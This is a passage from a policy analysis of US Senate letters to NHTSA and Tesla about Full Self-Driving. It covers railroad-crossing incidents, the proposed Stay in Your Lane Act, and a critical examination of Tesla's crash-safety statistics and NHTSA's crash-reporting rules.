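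The senators' next letter, written to NHTSA on 29 September 2025, was about railroad crossings. It cited an NBC News investigation in which at least six Tesla owners described near-collisions or crashes at or near train tracks with FSD on. In Ohio, a car drove through a lowered crossing arm and skidded off the road close to an oncoming train, although the signals had been flashing for several seconds. NHTSA had said only that it knew of the incidents and was in contact with Tesla. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Markey, he and Blumenthal asked for a formal investigation and an answer by 20 October.

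The senators also asked NHTSA to consider restricting FSD to the road and weather conditions it was designed for. It isn't clear that this would help. Crossings are an ordinary part of the streets Tesla sells FSD for use on. If Tesla designed the system to handle them, the restriction would change nothing, and the software would need to be fixed instead. If it didn't, the car would have to hand control back to the driver before every crossing. The senators did not say which case they had in mind.

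NHTSA opened a new investigation on 7 October, eight days after the letter. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed no one. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) focuses mainly on cars on FSD running red lights or moving into lanes of oncoming traffic. It mentions railroad crossings once, in a list of other situations the investigation will cover.

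NHTSA said that owners' complaints, crash reports and media reports had prompted the case, and did not credit the senators. The articles it listed came from MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes, not NBC. NHTSA had already worked with Maryland police on several incidents at one intersection, so the case was under way before the letter. The letter may have got railroad crossings onto the list, but NBC's report alone could have done so.

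NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions on 3 December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). News coverage in September 2026 still mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome, and the investigation appears to remain at the preliminary stage in December 2026.

Tesla doesn't seem to have solved the problem at crossings in the meantime. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes dashcam footage from the motoring journalist Lei Xing, whose car was running the newest version of FSD in August 2026. The car approached a crossing at 9 miles per hour with the lights flashing and the train's horn sounding, slowed down, and then tried to cross, so Xing braked. It was at least the third such case that Electrek had documented that year. The videos show that the fault was still present almost a year after the senators' letter, but there are too few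 of them to show how often FSD gets crossings wrong.

### The case against a software block

Tesla holds that the driver decides where to use the system. In its recall filing, the company describes Autosteer as a feature that drivers "may choose to engage" within certain limits, and says the driver is the operator of the car and responsible for its movement. A reasonable argument for this view is that a Level 2 driver has to watch the road everywhere, so she can judge whether a road suits the system. A map may also be out of date, and a block could take away help that an attentive driver finds useful on a quiet rural road.

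But Tesla already overrides the driver's choice. Autosteer won't engage when its conditions are not met, and since the recall a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings can lose Autopilot for a week. The argument also depends on drivers watching the road. Representative Krishnamoorthi's September 2026 letter on sleeping drivers cited 43 videos that NBC News had collected.

NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible, but in its October 2025 investigation it is asking whether FSD makes some moves too unexpectedly for the driver to step in. If it does, leaving the decision to the driver is a poor safeguard, even when the driver is fully alert.

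When NHTSA closed the Autopilot case, it did not explain why it had accepted stricter attention checks instead of a block. Its findings suggest that one reason was that better checks can help on every road, while a highway-only geofence doesn't help a driver who looks away on the highway or switches off Autosteer there by accident. Tesla also disputed the agency's analysis, so demanding a block might have meant a long legal fight, while the update began to go out within days. These are good reasons to have taken the update first, but weaker ones for having no rule on where the systems can operate more than two years later, since a car can have both a geofence and attention checks.

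### The Stay in Your Lane Act

With NHTSA unwilling to write such a rule, Markey and Blumenthal introduced the Stay in Your Lane Act, S. 3536, on 17 December 2025 to impose one by law. The bill applies to any system that can steer and control speed together for a sustained period, from Level 2 systems to driverless cars.

The manufacturer must define the system's domain (the conditions in which it is designed to function safely), declare it to NHTSA, and publish the same declaration on its website. It must then prevent the system from operating outside that domain, so a warning in the manual would no longer be enough.

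Under the bill, a company whose system operates outside its domain would face civil penalties, although the clause on fines does not mention companies that fail to declare a domain. Both duties would also count as safety standards in the part of the law on recalls, so NHTSA could seek a recall because a system had broken the rule, without first having to show that it was defective.

A company could still try to declare a very wide domain. NHTSA would receive the declaration, but the bill does not require the agency to approve it or the company to submit test results. If Tesla declared that FSD was designed for all public roads in all weather, the duty to stay within the domain would barely limit the system's use.

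The main obstacle to declaring a wide domain is the bill's definition of "safely" as "presenting no more than an inconsequential risk". A company that declared one would be stating publicly that it had designed its system to meet that standard everywhere in the domain. Regulators and injured people's lawyers could use that statement against the company after a crash at a railroad crossing. Tesla would also have to explain why it told NHTSA in 2023 that Autosteer was meant for controlled-access highways. But this pressure would mostly come after a crash, and the senators had criticised recalls for the same weakness. The bill would have been stronger if it had required companies to show NHTSA evidence for the domain they declared.

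The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Republicans control, on the day its sponsors introduced it. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

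## Whether Tesla's safety claims are supported: the letters on defects and crash data

A car can drive badly even on roads its software was designed for. The senators' first letters about this problem covered individual features. Four years later, the senators addressed the statistics Tesla uses to claim that FSD is safer than human drivers.

### The letter to Musk and Tesla's reply

On 8 February 2022, Markey and Blumenthal wrote to Musk about driving behavior that Tesla had deliberately programmed. FSD version 10.3, released in October 2021, let the car roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It also offered three driving profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, and the car followed other traffic more closely in Assertive. Tesla had recalled the nearly 54,000 cars running this software the week before the letter, as the senators acknowledged (Office of U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal,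 2022). Shepardson attributes the recall to pressure from regulators, and the letter came too late to have caused it.

The rolling stop was the senators' best example because nobody could call it a malfunction. Their other main concern was "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard with nothing in front of it. NHTSA was reviewing drivers' complaints, and the senators wrote that reports had risen sharply since October. Complaints can rise because phantom braking has become more frequent, but also because there are more cars or a news story has prompted owners to write in.

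They asked Tesla six questions and wanted answers by 22 February:

1. Who approved rolling stops, and why?
2. What did each driving profile do?
3. Did any Tesla feature still break traffic laws or let drivers tell the car to break them?
4. Which unlawful features had Tesla withdrawn, and had it told NHTSA and issued recalls?
5. What had Tesla done about phantom braking, and had it worked?
6. Did every car with Autopilot or FSD have a cabin camera that restricted the system when someone covered the lens or the driver looked away?

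Rohan Patel, Tesla's senior director of public policy, replied on 4 March. In the passages that Reuters and Bloomberg quoted, he addressed only part of the sixth question, writing that the torque sensor in the steering wheel helps keep drivers attentive, much as Tesla had told Markey in 2019. They did not quote him on the camera, the rolling stops or the braking. He conceded that both systems need the driver's "constant monitoring and attention". The senators called the reply "more evasion and deflection" and told Tesla to "follow the law and prioritize safety", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Defends Autopilot Safety in Response to Senators*.

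In February 2023, Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars with FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving, because of crash risk. The senators said in a joint statement that NHTSA had "rightly pushed" Tesla into a recall they considered long overdue (Office of U.S. Senator Ed Markey, 2023).

The two recalls support the senators' charge that Tesla released software that behaved unsafely. They don't refute Patel's main claim, that Autopilot and FSD help customers "drive safer than the average driver in the U.S.", because a system could handle stop signs badly and still crash less often than people do. Testing that claim requires a crash rate, calculated from the number of crashes and the number of miles driven.

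### Counting crashes without counting miles

NHTSA began collecting reports of the crashes in 2021 through its Standing General Order, first issued to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* now requires a company to report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

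The agency published its first batch of crash data on 15 June 2022, and the senators wrote to its administrator, Steven Cliff, the same day. They praised the release and asked for strong enforcement to follow. They pointed out that Teslas accounted for "a staggering 273" of 392 crashes involving driver assistance (Office of U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2022).

That is 70 percent, but it doesn't show that Teslas crash more. NHTSA does not collect the number of cars each company has on the road or how far they travel, so nobody could tell from the data whether 273 was a lot. The agency also warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically, as Tesla's do, will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. The senators came close to drawing a conclusion from figures that could not be compared, which they later accused Tesla of doing.

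### How Tesla arrived at "10x safer"

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer" and that this would help sell it. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim at a shareholder meeting in November, where Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". By then Tesla had removed Autopilot from the calculation. The company now claims on its website that FSD is about seven times safer than the average human driver, which is equivalent to about 85 percent fewer crashes.

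Reuters examined these figures in an investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished on 28 May 2026. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters, and ten considered it misleading marketing. Markey and Blumenthal based much of their 16 June letter to NHTSA on this article. They raised four statistical objections in the letter (Office of U.S. Senator Ed Markey, 2026).

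Tesla counts a major crash on FSD when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. For the US average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many cars are towed even though their airbags did not deploy.

Suppose two fleets of identical cars, with equally good drivers, each cover 100 million miles. Each fleet has 100 crashes in which the car is towed, and the airbags deploy in 50 of them. The first fleet's maker counts only the airbag crashes for its own cars, which gives one every 2 million miles, but counts all the towed cars for the other fleet, which gives one every million miles. Its cars look twice as safe, even though both fleets have the same crash rate.

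The effect is larger with the real data. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid Tesla's comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three. The same correction would reduce Tesla's current claim of seven times to a little over two, although Benedetti corrected the older figure, which included Autopilot.

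Tesla argues on its website that the federal tow-away sample comes closest to its own major crashes in severity, because police-reported crashes are mostly minor and the fatal-crash database is too narrow. That is a fair reason to pick the sample, but it doesn't explain why Tesla ignored the airbag crashes recorded in it. Tesla says only that it wanted to filter the data as little as possible. It also points out that many crashes never reach the police, which would make the average US driver look safer than they are. This does bias the comparison against Tesla, but probably less for crashes bad enough to need a tow truck.

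Tesla's claim about minor crashes has a further weakness. The company estimated the US average for minor crashes by multiplying its estimate for major crashes by the ratio of minor to major crashes among Teslas that people drive themselves. Any error in the estimate for major crashes therefore carries over, so the figure for minor crashes is not independent support for the figure for major ones.

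The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old. Newer cars from almost any maker have features such as automatic emergency braking that prevent crashes whether or not the car can steer itself.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer whom the senators cite, examined Tesla's highway figures in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (November 2025). They show 8.9 million miles between major crashes on FSD, against 1.5 million for the US average, but a Tesla with modern safety features and a human driver goes about 5 million. Most of the gap exists without FSD, which adds a factor of about 1.8. The rest comes from some mixture of newer cars, different drivers and the airbag mismatch, which these figures can't separate.

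Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla says this allows for the time a driver needs to see a hazard and take over. Koopman replies that a surprised driver can need much longer.

Suppose FSD drifts towards the wrong lane and the commuter grabs the wheel, swerves, loses control and hits a barrier eight seconds later. If the airbag fires, Tesla has to report the crash to NHTSA, but its safety statistics attribute the crash to her driving. NHTSA's longer window can also include crashes that FSD probably had nothing to do with, such as one where she switches FSD off at her exit and another driver runs a red light and hits her 25 seconds later. No one outside Tesla and NHTSA knows how many crashes fall between the two limits. Tesla could publish its crash rate using both windows, since it already has to report the crashes in the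 longer one.

Tesla relies on its cars to report their own crashes, but a violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data. A few missing cases would barely change a rate based on hundreds of airbag crashes, but they could greatly change a death rate, which Tesla's safety report doesn't include.

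The senators also quoted former Tesla workers who had labelled video from FSD cars and did not trust the system. Their accounts are weaker evidence than the statistics because the workers saw only the clips managers assigned to them, and Reuters did not see the footage. The letter also describes "repeated incidents" of a Tesla hitting a concrete wall, but Reuters had reported one.

### Tesla's better comparison

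Tesla says the most valid test is to compare its cars on FSD with its cars under human control, and on this it has a point. Both groups report crashes in the same way, so the airbag mismatch disappears, and both have modern safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, includes this comparison for North America from January to October 2025:

| Type of road | Major crashes per million miles, human driving | Major crashes per million miles, FSD | Difference |
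|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Major through road | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Busier town street | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Residential or service road | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |

On these figures, cars on FSD travel 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major crashes. That is far less than seven times, but it would still be a large benefit if FSD caused it. The data also had some outside scrutiny, as Tesla spent several months auditing it with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

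The five-second rule probably can't explain the whole gap. FSD had 382 major crashes in the period. At the human-driving rate for each type of road, it would have had about 750, so the rule would have to exclude nearly as many FSD crashes as Tesla counted. Lost transmissions are even less likely to explain the gap, since they also affect crashes under human control.

The bigger problem is that drivers choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles are counted as human driving. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and it describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause. The age problem also partly remains. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, a recent generation of Tesla's onboard computer, while the human-driving figures appear to include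 older Teslas.

Koopman concluded from the November 2025 report that a fair test might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving without it. The later breakdown by road makes a safety benefit more plausible, but it doesn't rule out his concern, because nobody outside Tesla can check how much the results depend on which miles are compared.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a better method. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the kinds of road they use, and publishes the results with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

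Even a perfect version of Tesla's comparison would measure FSD with a human supervising it. If the driver brakes for a cyclist that FSD missed, the trip still counts as crash-free miles on FSD. The figures therefore can't show how FSD would perform without an attentive driver. Musk came close to concluding that FSD doesn't need one when he told shareholders at the November meeting that Tesla was almost comfortable letting drivers text at the wheel.

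Tesla has kept publishing such claims since the senators' letter. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports that in September Tesla claimed 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD over 63 million miles of customer driving in Europe. An EU committee was due to vote on approving FSD a month later. At its North American rate, FSD would have about a dozen major crashes over that distance, too few to calculate a precise ratio.

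### What the senators asked NHTSA to do

In the June 2026 letter, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report miles driven, the number of vehicles on the road, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. They also asked for reports of incidents that didn't involve a crash, such as traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles, and for the data and methods behind any safety claim made publicly.

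NHTSA had turned down much of this three weeks earlier, when it answered similar requests from the public in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its 26 May notice about renewing the Standing General Order. The agency wrote that the order is an early-warning tool for defects, that adding mileage would change its focus and burden, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near-misses or independent checks of the data, and it kept the 30-second window. The senators cited the notice and told NHTSA to close the gap, "not accept it".

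For finding defects, the agency's position is reasonable. One report of a car driving into the path of a train is enough reason to start asking questions, however many miles other cars have covered. But the order can't be used to test a claim like "seven times safer", and the burden argument is weak in Tesla's case, since the company already counts its miles by type of road. The senators' most useful proposal may be the one on data behind public claims, which would place no burden on a company that made no such claims.

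They also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla "redact all details" of its crashes. This overstates the problem, because companies can claim confidentiality for only three of the fields NHTSA publishes: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Those are the fields an outsider would most want to read, though. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla had redacted the reasons. NHTSA says the law bars it from releasing such material while a valid claim stands, but its chief counsel can reject a claim, and the senators were right to ask how often that happens.

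The letter set a deadline of 6 July (Reuters reported it as 7 July). NHTSA said only that it had received the letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). No answer appears to have become public by December 2026. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims in May, the agency referred the questions to the FTC, which declined to comment.

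The reporting rules don't seem to have changed either. NHTSA plans to make the Standing General Order a permanent regulation, which would give the senators another chance to press for mileage data. It had planned to propose the rule in November 2025, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, and in May 2026 it was still planning to. Ten days after the senators' letter, the agency moved further from what they wanted by withdrawing a proposed programme that would have offered companies exemptions from vehicle standards in return for reporting and public disclosure, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

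Markey had already tried to require mileage reporting by law. On 29 January 2026 he introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make NHTSA require reports of miles traveled, unplanned stops, and injuries to drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Representative Kevin Mullin of California had introduced a House version in July 2025. Markey refers to autonomous vehicles in his announcement (Office of U.S. Senator Ed Markey, 2026), a term that would exclude a Level 2 system like FSD. However, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which supports the bill, expects it to cover driver assistance too. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as the Stay in Your Lane Act.
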